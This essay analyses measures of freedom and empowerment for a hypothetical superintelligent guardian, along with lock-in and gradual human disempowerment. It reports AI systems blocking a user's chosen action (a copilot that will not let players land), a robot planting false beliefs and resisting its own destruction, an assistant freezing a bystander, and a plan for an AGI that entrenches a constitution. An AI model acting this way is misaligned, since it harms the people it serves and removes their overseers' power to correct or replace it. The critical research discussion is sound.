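A superintelligence that promised to keep humanity's future open would need a way to tell when it was failing, as would anyone trying to hold it to that promise. Economists have long tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person, and AI researchers have trained assistants to increase people's control over their surroundings. Neither group designed its measures for guardians and wards, but a hypothetical case shows how they would apply.

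Suppose a superintelligence governs, and people can vote to replace their constitution with any other on a list. One list has eight very different constitutions, ranging from a loose federation of towns to a strong central state. Another has sixty-four that differ only in the size of the upper house, which ranges from 100 to 163 seats. A third has only one constitution, so people can never replace it. A good measure of openness should rate the first list far above the second, and the second only slightly above the third.

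### Counting options

Simply counting options gives the sixty-four constitutions eight times the freedom of the eight. This looks absurd, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting follows from three conditions that each sound reasonable. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains the result in terms of menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will pick one:

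1. Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose there are four constitutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. By condition 1, the menus {*a*} and {*c*} are equal, so by condition 3, adding *b* to both makes {*a*, *b*} equal to {*b*, *c*}. The menus {*b*} and {*d*} are also equal, so adding *c* to both makes {*b*, *c*} equal to {*c*, *d*}. Therefore {*a*, *b*} equals {*c*, *d*}, and the same steps show that any two menus of the same size are equal. Conditions 2 and 3 together imply that adding an option always improves a menu, so menus are ranked by size alone. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

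Condition 1 is the main reason the ranking ignores what the options are. In a sense, it is true that someone who can only be a surgeon has no more choice than someone who can only be a slave, since neither has any. But condition 3 extends this indifference to menus of every size. Foster confirms this by weakening the other two conditions. He requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, and drops the part of condition 3 about removing options. The rankings that remain still depend only on the number of options, though they may treat all menus above a certain size as equal.

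Counting options up to a maximum resembles Archard's proposal that a child needs only enough options. But if the maximum were eight, sixty-four nearly identical constitutions would score the same as eight different ones.

Without condition 1, and with no information about what people want, we can still say that a menu offers at least as much freedom as any smaller menu it contains. This rule is hard to dispute, but it ranks very few menus. If none of the sixty-four constitutions is among the eight, neither list contains the other, so the rule does not rank them. It also does not determine whether people have more or less freedom after a guardian closes one option and opens another.

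### Flexibility and the worth of options

Knowing what people want makes many more comparisons possible. Economists traditionally value a menu of options by the one a person is known to prefer most. Foster describes a graduate called Jill whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By this method, a society that allowed her only civil engineering would serve her as well as one that offered her every profession, because she would choose engineering anyway.

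The economist Amartya Sen rejects both this method and bare counting. He thinks a wider range of real opportunities can matter even when the final choice is the same, but that the worth of the options matters too. He argues that society should secure what he calls capabilities, which Foster defines as people's real freedoms to achieve "beings and doings they value and have reason to value". On this view, a sixty-fourth option for the size of an upper house adds almost nothing, since hardly anybody has reason to value it.

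A different reason for wanting a wider menu comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and lamb to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only lamb, even though she will eat just one dish. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In the form that the economist Sadowski gives it, the value of a menu *A* is

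$$V(A)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,\max_{x\in A} u_s(x)$$

where each *s* is a taste she might turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is how likely it is, and *u* with the subscript *s* is how good each option would be by that taste. In words, we find the best option on the menu for each possible taste and then take the average.

Suppose future citizens are equally likely to care most about stability, equality, local self-rule or religious tradition. For each of these concerns, one of the eight different constitutions scores 90. The sixty-four similar ones all score 90 for stability and 30 for each of the other three. The list of eight is then worth 90, while the list of sixty-four is worth (90 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4, or 45. A single constitution from the sixty-four is also worth 45, so the other sixty-three add nothing. This measure therefore ranks the list of eight higher, whereas counting the constitutions would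 favor the list of sixty-four.

### The value of waiting

Keeping options open can also be worthwhile when consequences are uncertain. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ignoring this gain makes people too ready to take irreversible steps, such as building on wild land.

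Suppose a society must eventually commit permanently to plan X or plan Y. Plan X will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal chances, and plan Y is worth 60. Committing to X now yields (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 on average, the same as committing to Y. But if the society can first learn what X is worth, it will choose X if X is worth 100 and Y if X is worth 20. This yields (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 on average, so waiting is worth 20.

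A superintelligence might not need to wait to learn the answer. Suppose it can forecast the value of X and is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half. If it forecasts 100 and chooses X, the average result is 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*). If it forecasts 20, it chooses Y, which is worth 60. The two forecasts are equally common, so acting at once yields 40 + 40*q* on average. The gain from waiting is then

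$$80-(40+40q)=40(1-q).$$

If the forecast is no better than a coin toss, the gain is the original 20. It falls to 4 when the guardian is right 90% of the time, to 0.4 at 99%, and to zero at 100%. When the gain is that small, even a slight disadvantage to waiting could favour acting at once.

Kreps's measure fails for the same reason. If the guardian assigns a probability of one to future citizens caring most about stability, the set of eight constitutions, the set of sixty-four and the set of one all have a value of 90, so locking in a single constitution appears to lose nothing. A guardian that can shape people's tastes could even make this forecast come true.

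A better forecast is a good reason to advise people but a weaker reason to decide for them. If the superintelligence knows that X will be worth 100, it can usually tell people so, and they can gain the same 100 by choosing X themselves. If they don't believe it, they may choose Y and end up 40 worse off, and the superintelligence then has to weigh that loss against their claim to decide.

Foster's discussion of Jill suggests why that claim might hold even with a perfect forecast. He imagines three ways she might end up as a teacher: society could rule out engineering because it considers the job unsuitable for women, a local chieftain could press her to adopt his preferences, or an official could choose for her. Even if she would have chosen teaching anyway, and so has lost nothing in the outcome, Foster thinks a flawed process may change how we judge that outcome. Sen distinguishes this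 process aspect of freedom from the opportunities a person has, and his *Freedom of Choice* (1987) contrasts freedom's intrinsic value with its instrumental role. Option value is instrumental, so a good enough forecast can replace it, but if people are entitled to make a decision, as Feinberg thought adults were, no forecast can replace their making it.

A superintelligent guardian's measure of openness shouldn't depend on what the guardian expects people to want. Otherwise, the future would seem to need less protection as the guardian got better at predicting what people will want.

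### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that uses no information about what anybody wants. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future situation. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of an agent in a state *s* as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

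where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* with the subscript *T* is the state of the world *T* steps later, and *I* is the mutual information between them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the result:

$$I(A;S_T\mid s)=H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A,s).$$

The entropy *H* measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The maximum ranges over every way of choosing actions, so the measure depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

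In a deterministic world, the actions fully determine the result, so the last term is zero. The remaining term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. An electorate that can install any of eight constitutions therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment over its constitution. With sixty-four constitutions it has 6 bits, and after lock-in, when only one constitution is possible, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

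Empowerment depends on how much people's actions affect what happens, not only on how many outcomes are possible. Suppose a superintelligence picks one of the eight constitutions by lottery every ten years and ignores all votes. People live under many different constitutions, but their empowerment is zero because nothing they do affects the draw. Occasional disobedience also reduces empowerment more than one might expect. If there are two constitutions and the superintelligence installs the winner of the vote nine times out of ten, and the loser otherwise, people have only about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if it always obeyed.

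A great advantage of this measure is that a guardian's certainty about what people want does not reduce it. But like counting, it scores the sixty-four similar constitutions well above the eight different ones. We could avoid this by treating constitutions that differ only in the size of the upper house as the same state, which would give the sixty-four a score of 0 bits. Someone would still have to decide which differences matter, though, and the guardian could make almost any arrangement look open or closed by changing how it describes the world.

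The measurement also depends on how far ahead it looks. If people may amend their constitution only once every fifty years, and the next chance is forty years away, they have 0 bits over the next ten years and 3 bits over the next fifty. A guardian that looked only a few years ahead would notice many permanent losses too late.

### Assistants that increase people's control

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train assistants that do not know what a person is trying to do. In their example, someone wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, or it could clear the hallway and let them walk wherever they want. Maximising empowerment favours clearing the hallway.

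In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 55 per cent of trials when neither was correct, and in 50 per cent when it considered every square a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person took about five steps on average to reach the goal, compared with fewer than three with the best goal-inferring assistant.

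Du and colleagues then asked twenty people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags shared the controls. Players landed successfully in 17 per cent of attempts with an ordinary copilot, and in 33 per cent when the copilot was also rewarded for keeping the craft controllable. Because empowerment itself takes too long to compute, the researchers used the spread of positions the craft would reach under random controls as a rough estimate of it.

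When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and would not let the player land. Landing ends the game and closes every other option, so a guardian that maximised options would have a reason to prevent it. People want options partly so that they can take one and give up the rest, but a guardian with this aim for a whole society could keep them from marrying, founding a religion or settling a constitutional dispute, because each of these closes some options.

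Later researchers found ways to estimate empowerment with less computation, or replaced it with the number of states a person can reach. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was, and trained an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with eighteen participants, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and participants accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent.

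This is an attractive model for a guardian, which would do the routine work and leave the decisions to people. But the assistant stops only when it can't predict what the person will write, so a system that could predict everything would write the whole program. Ellis and colleagues trained ordinary language models for a modest task, so this is no criticism of their assistant. But a superintelligence would need some other sign that a decision belongs to people, such as a rule that they decide constitutional changes however predictable the vote.

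### A measure of human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should aim directly at increasing human power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. A robot that did not know where the person wanted to go learned, in all five training runs, to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

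A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised measure from a list of axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu had derived counting. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate a number *C* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the person would achieve that goal, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. The person's power in bits is

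$$I=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest setting it to 2. If someone can achieve any of *k* goals for certain, this is log₂ *k*, the same as empowerment. The exponent rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

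Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for human error, so more options are not always better, because people who face too many will more often pick the wrong one. With ζ at 2 and people who choose fairly reliably (3 on their scale), the best number of options is about nineteen. The robot would also sometimes ask people to confirm an irreversible command, because they might have given it by mistake and because a delay leaves them in charge for longer. But it would eventually obey, since otherwise people would never have had that option, and so it would avoid the endless hovering in Lunar Lander.

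The measure becomes more relevant to a guardian when it combines many people's power. Heitzig and Potham use the formula

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where *I* with the subscript *h* is the power of person *h*, and a higher value of ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, taking away a person's last choice between two options cannot be justified by giving any amount of extra power to *one* other person who also has 1 bit. If ξ is 3, it cannot be justified by gains to seven such people. By the same formula, protecting one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others would require a value of about 33. So the formula can protect individuals almost absolutely, but only if its designers choose to make it do so.

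Whoever designs the measure must also choose how much the future counts. The axioms require the robot to give later disempowerment less weight than disempowerment today. In the 2025 test, Heitzig and Potham discounted by 1 per cent per time step. If a step were a year, disempowerment in 2190 would count only about a quarter as much as in 2050. A guardian that held choices in trust for later generations would need a much lower discount rate.

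Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot pursuing their aim might give people false beliefs about one another if these helped them to cooperate. They also acknowledge that it might let people pause it but would usually stop them from destroying it, because people would permanently have less power without its help. This would be awkward in a trustee, since the more people came to depend on the robot, the more reason it would have to keep them from getting rid of it. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as though there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or even against people's power. This would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

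### Empowering one person at another's expense

How a measure combines different people's power matters partly because helping one person can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that served only the user. They generated 400 layouts and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on what it could do and what it aimed at.

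The highest and lowest figures both came from assistants that could move any box and briefly freeze the bystander. The assistant that tried to infer the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, apparently because it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander. The one that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in only 27 per cent. The assistant's aim therefore mattered more than its abilities. Sometimes the assistant did harm by not acting. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

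In a follow-up experiment on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the combined empowerment of user and bystander. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The combined reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. These are toy worlds, and the bystander could not learn to resist, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The mechanism is general, though, and a superintelligence that served only people alive today could use up the options of later generations. They are in a worse position than the bystander because they do not yet exist and cannot obstruct it.

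### A measure for the moderate reading

The moderate reading protects a real choice within each important part of life, so no single total can measure it. Suppose people can choose among eight religions and eight kinds of work, which gives them 64 combinations, or 6 bits. If a guardian abolishes seven of the religions and creates fifty-six new kinds of work, the total stays the same, but nobody can choose a religion any more. A guardian should therefore assess religion, work, marriage, government and the rest separately, and should not be able to offset a loss in one with a gain in another.

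Within each part of life, the best candidate for a measure is what Foster calls effective freedom. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option according to *every* preference in a given range. This ranking places the eight different constitutions above the sixty-four similar ones, because the eight are just as good for people who value stability and better for everyone else. The sixty-four are no better than one. Unlike Kreps's formula, the ranking uses no probabilities. If the range consists of preferences that people might reasonably come to hold, rather than those the guardian expects them to hold, then neither a perfect forecast nor a campaign to change people's tastes can make a locked constitution count as open.

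The measure depends heavily on that range of preferences. Foster shows that with only one preference, effective freedom reduces to having the best option, as in the traditional treatment of Jill. With every logically possible preference, it reduces to the rule that a menu ranks above only the menus it contains, because somebody might care above all about having exactly 137 seats in the upper house. A sensible range lies between these extremes, and choosing it requires judging which preferences are reasonable. Millum said Feinberg had not supplied this judgment, and no formula supplies it either. But the measure makes the judgment explicit, so people could publish the range, argue about it and add to it.

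Effective freedom also leaves many menus unranked. If the list of sixty-four constitutions were slightly better for stability and the list of eight much better for everything else, neither would rank higher. Arrow proposed assigning probabilities to the preferences and taking an average, which would produce a ranking but make it depend on the guardian's forecasts again. It seems better to accept that the measure can't rank some menus, and to leave those cases to a vote.

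Empowerment would still be useful as a warning sign. If the electorate has 0 bits of empowerment over its constitution, nothing people do can change the constitution. Empowerment has to be measured for the electorate as a whole, because the loss of a single vote among millions would barely change the measurement. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define a group's power by the goals its members can achieve together, though their main formula uses only individuals.

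Finally, the measure should count only options that people can take without the guardian's permission. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) defines power in this way for people advised by an AI that can only give advice. A person's power is what she can guarantee for herself whatever the AI tells her, for every goal she might have. Oberman links this to the republican idea that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do.

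Extended to superintelligent care, this definition implies that people could guarantee themselves almost nothing, however long the list of constitutions, because a superintelligence with decisive power could ignore any vote. They would have real options only to the extent that it had bound itself to respect them. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure assumes that the robot will take the worst action its commitments do not rule out, although they use this assumption only to model how cautious people would plan. If we used it to measure effective freedom, eight constitutions would count only if the superintelligence could not refuse them, not if it merely intended to allow them.

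## Which decisions would close humanity's options for good?

Almost everything a guardian does closes some option. A superintelligence that builds a dam floods a valley where people might have lived, and if it leaves the river alone, nobody gets the electricity. It therefore needs a way to pick out the few decisions that would close humanity's options for good. Four questions would do most of the work:

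1. How long would the loss last?
2. How much would it cost to undo?
3. How many kinds of life would it rule out?
4. Could the people it affects still object, with some chance of changing the result?

This test is a reconstruction, and no single question in it is enough. Graeme's refusal to have his daughter baptised as an infant meant she could never join that sect, whatever she did later, but it closed only one option. A twenty-year ban on all worship would be temporary, but it would rule out far more, and it would be permanent for anyone who died before it ended. The fourth question matters because people who can still object may reverse even a very bad decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it.

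Writers on AI usually call a lasting loss of this kind lock-in, though they disagree about what the word should mean. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill says the best definition he knows is from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has disappeared. This definition suits MacAskill, who wants to find out whether anyone today can predictably affect the distant future. It also covers a society whose ruler could change it at any time but never will, which a definition that required change to be impossible would miss.

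A right to an open future, though, depends on whether later people could change an arrangement if they wanted to, not on whether the future is predictable. Suppose every generation for ten thousand years considers abolishing elections and freely votes to keep them, as any good forecaster would have expected. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, elections are then locked in, but nobody has lost an option. Conversely, choosing constitutions by lottery would keep the future uncertain and leave people powerless. A guardian that won't let people change an arrangement takes that option away even if nothing else prevents the change, so MacAskill's unbending ruler still closes off options.

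### Extinction

Human extinction is the worst possible outcome on all four questions because it lasts forever, rules out every kind of human life, and leaves nobody to undo it or object.

MacAskill nevertheless thinks extinction is less special than people assume. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and only partly whether anyone does. This matters to someone who wants the universe to contain a flourishing civilisation, but it has no bearing on what a guardian owes a six-year-old, because the child gains nothing from a successor species.

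The right to an open future does not rule out voluntary extinction, because Feinberg gave future people no right to be born. A superintelligence that killed everyone would wrong the people it killed, and one that sterilised everyone would wrong those who wanted children or might have wanted them later. But if all adults chose not to have children, humanity would end without anyone losing a choice that was rightfully theirs. Anyone who thinks this would be terrible needs another reason, such as the value of the lives that would have followed.

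Measures against extinction can also close options. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine that terrorists with engineered pathogens have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government is worth 99 on average and forming it is worth 95. The numbers are invented, and with a 10 per cent risk of extinction the government would be the better choice. But the example still gives a guardian reason not to treat survival as the only option worth protecting.

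### A constitution that an AI enforces

Suppose a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last indefinitely. Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, MacAskill explains how it could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can:

1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
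2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, either by letting it run the country or by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working versions, which change as they learn, still have the same goal.

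Earlier rulers had nothing like the fourth step. The judges who interpret the U.S. Constitution did not write it, and MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Advanced technology would also remove many of the usual reasons regimes fall. Rulers die, but if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he might have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face no upheaval from new inventions.

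A regime could start this process before it had all these tools. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the government to last permanently, each period has to be safer than the last as well as longer. If the risk of losing power stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

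The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that values can be locked in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values still change, and that software is immortal too but still deteriorates. He adds that lock-in would require one power to take over the world, which he thinks would take a sudden and unlikely leap in a single AI's abilities. Even then, he says, that power would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Some believers in lock-in also admit that the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, calls his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

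Hanson's examples of drift are not very close to MacAskill's proposal, because no city has a perfect copy of its founders to consult. Superintelligent care already assumes a guardian with decisive power, so doubts about whether one could arise don't apply here. Values might still drift, since an AGI from 2050 would have to apply its constitution to situations nobody had imagined, and its rulings might surprise everyone. But this would help people in 2190 very little because, as in the lottery, they would have no power to change the rules themselves, even if the rules changed.

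### People designed to agree

A guardian would not need to enforce a constitution on people who were incapable of wanting a different one. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed to support it could do without surveillance, because nobody would rebel. The ability to choose preferences could also do harm without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designs its successors to share its values could end moral progress while believing it was passing on its best qualities.

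Adults might also redesign their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain that no evidence would ever count against the faith. The most durable preferences would be those a person also wants to keep. In MacAskill's example, someone chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference.

A redesign of this kind would look mild on the second question, because the technology that installed a preference could probably remove it easily. But the preference would last, because nobody would ask to have it removed. People would also remain free to object, in the sense that no one would stop them, so here the fourth question has to cover whether they could come to want to object, as well as whether they would be allowed to. On the third question, a built-in wish to obey is worse than almost any law, because it affects a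 person's work, faith, marriage and politics.

The main reason for doubt is that the redesign would have to reach nearly everyone. If one family in a hundred declined, their descendants could argue for undoing it, and some of the redesigned might listen. Parents also want different things for their children, which makes a uniform result less likely. However, MacAskill warns that social pressure might lead many people to adopt a fixed abhorrence of whatever views their community condemns. Many changes to human nature would not close off any options. A child without the gene for a fatal disease has more choices than a child with it. A guardian should therefore worry less about changes to bodies than about changes to what people are able to want, especially if those changes also prevent people from revising them.

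### Resources beyond Earth

People who lose territory on Earth can often hope that they or their descendants will win it back, but MacAskill thinks this might not be true in space. He borrows the term "defence-dominance" from international relations, where it means that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If star systems were defence-dominant forever, their first owners could keep them for as long as they liked. If star systems went to whoever claimed them first, the most powerful group when settlement began would end up with essentially everything, while an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close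 to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

Missing the chance to own a star would at first rule out hardly any kinds of life. A nurse on Earth could still change her job, religion or country, and by Millum's reasoning about property, she would have had no right to any particular star anyway. The danger to people on Earth comes from closer resources. As MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others and dominate them without a war. People elsewhere might then lose their say over their own governments, a far broader loss than the chance to own a star.

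The claim that defence will permanently dominate is a guess about weapons that nobody has built, so it would be unwise to assume that it is true or that it is false. How much a spacecraft launch would settle depends on who controls the spacecraft afterwards. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. If an assembly of all countries controlled those instructions, people could go on debating how to use the galaxy long after the launch, but if only the company that launched the spacecraft controlled them, the launch might decide almost everything.

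### A loss that nobody decides on

A constitution, a redesign and a land grab all begin with a decision that someone could refuse to make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might lose its influence without any such decision. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Employers pay workers because they need their labour. Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, every firm and ministry has a reason to use it, and each replacement gives institutions less reason to take people into account.

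Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work and often have less reason to listen to those citizens. Strikes do little damage to an economy that runs without workers, and a government with an automated army doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, firms that no longer need people can use their wealth to shape laws and culture, and those laws can make it easier to replace more people.

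The process becomes irreversible because people need influence to regain what they have lost. They might keep every formal right, including the vote, and still find that officials could safely ignore election results.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this leave out how societies respond to threats. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, but people also organise, protest and vote against changes they dislike, and different countries take different paths. People also act on what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it, and similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before it arrives. Jedlička concludes that the path could branch, reverse or change suddenly.

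This is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but a weaker reason to think people could reverse it late. Refusing to work wins concessions only while somebody needs the workers. If the conflict comes early, people may keep their options open, but if cheap goods keep everyone comfortable until the last jobs have gone, the protests may come too late to matter. A guardian should therefore monitor how much leverage people would have if they changed their minds, as well as how satisfied they are now.

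The slide could also begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work expresses values their human members do not hold, the economy and culture could drift away from what humans want while people still appear to be in charge.

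Superintelligent care would prevent the worst result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a caring superintelligence would keep providing for people it did not need. But it would not restore people's leverage. They would have food, money and a vote only as long as the superintelligence wanted them to.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Ord has suggested a length of centuries or more, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her co-authors perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

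Hanson (2021) opposes a long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In his later review of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that any power strong enough to hold back competition to allow for reflection could cause the lock-in that the reflection is supposed to prevent. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty and calls it the lock-in paradox, since people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in. Under superintelligent care, a power that strong already exists, so a long reflection would not have to create one. The reflection could even restrain that power if the same ban on irreversible acts also applied to the guardian.

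The reflection also differs from a childhood. Feinberg's child can use the saved options at eighteen, but about four hundred generations would live and die during a reflection of ten thousand years, each giving up some choices to preserve options that only later people would use. So the reflection fits Feinberg's duty best if it forbids only a few things, such as permanent constitutions and claims on other stars, and lets people in the meantime found religions, reform their governments and make their own mistakes.

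MacAskill's more recent and more general idea is viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one form it might take. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a supposedly ideal society that later generations usually find horrible, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people later want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

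He compares humanity to a teenager who may have little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. Feinberg could have used the same comparison, and for most purposes the two would give a guardian the same advice. Both would tell it not to impose its own idea of the good life, to prepare people to choose, and to delay decisions it cannot undo.

Viatopia and Feinberg's right to an open future differ when people choose badly. Options matter in a viatopia because they make a near-best future more likely, while for Feinberg they also matter because the choice belongs to the person who makes it. A teenager who gets an excellent education and then drifts into a dull job has wasted some of that education, but her parents have still done their duty.

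*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy on a restored Earth or beyond it. Suppose people in 2190 choose such a life on Earth alone and leave the rest of the galaxy empty. On a moral view that counts every additional happy life as an equal gain, they would be giving up almost everything of value. A superintelligence that held this view and aimed at a near-best future would have a reason to make sure, well in advance, that they did not choose it. A trustee could tell them what they were giving up, but it would have to accept their decision and keep it open for their grandchildren, who might want to leave.

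The last item on MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. A follower of Feinberg should be wary of this item. Some protection against a sudden coup is sensible, but the same stability could also hinder people who might decide, after long thought, that they don't want their society to be a stage on the way to another.

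### Commitments that expire

*How to Make the Future Better* recommends four ways of keeping options open: preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about space, making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and slowing the rapid improvement of AI by AI. Temporary arrangements are the easiest of these to write into law. Every major new law or institution would lapse after, say, twenty years unless people renewed it. The term could also depend on how much computation had taken place, which would make sense if AI systems did decades of thinking in a single year.

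Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, that "no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law", and that every law naturally expires after nineteen years. His proposal is closer to Feinberg than viatopia is, because he based it on what each generation is entitled to decide, not on how well it will decide. The United States did not adopt the rule. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) use the U.S. Constitution as an example of how strongly old institutions constrain later decisions. They note that institutions tend to persist simply because they function, and suggest making them "better at getting better" through experiment and learning instead of working towards a fixed blueprint.

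MacAskill's example of a temporary commitment that worked is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating definitive ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join.

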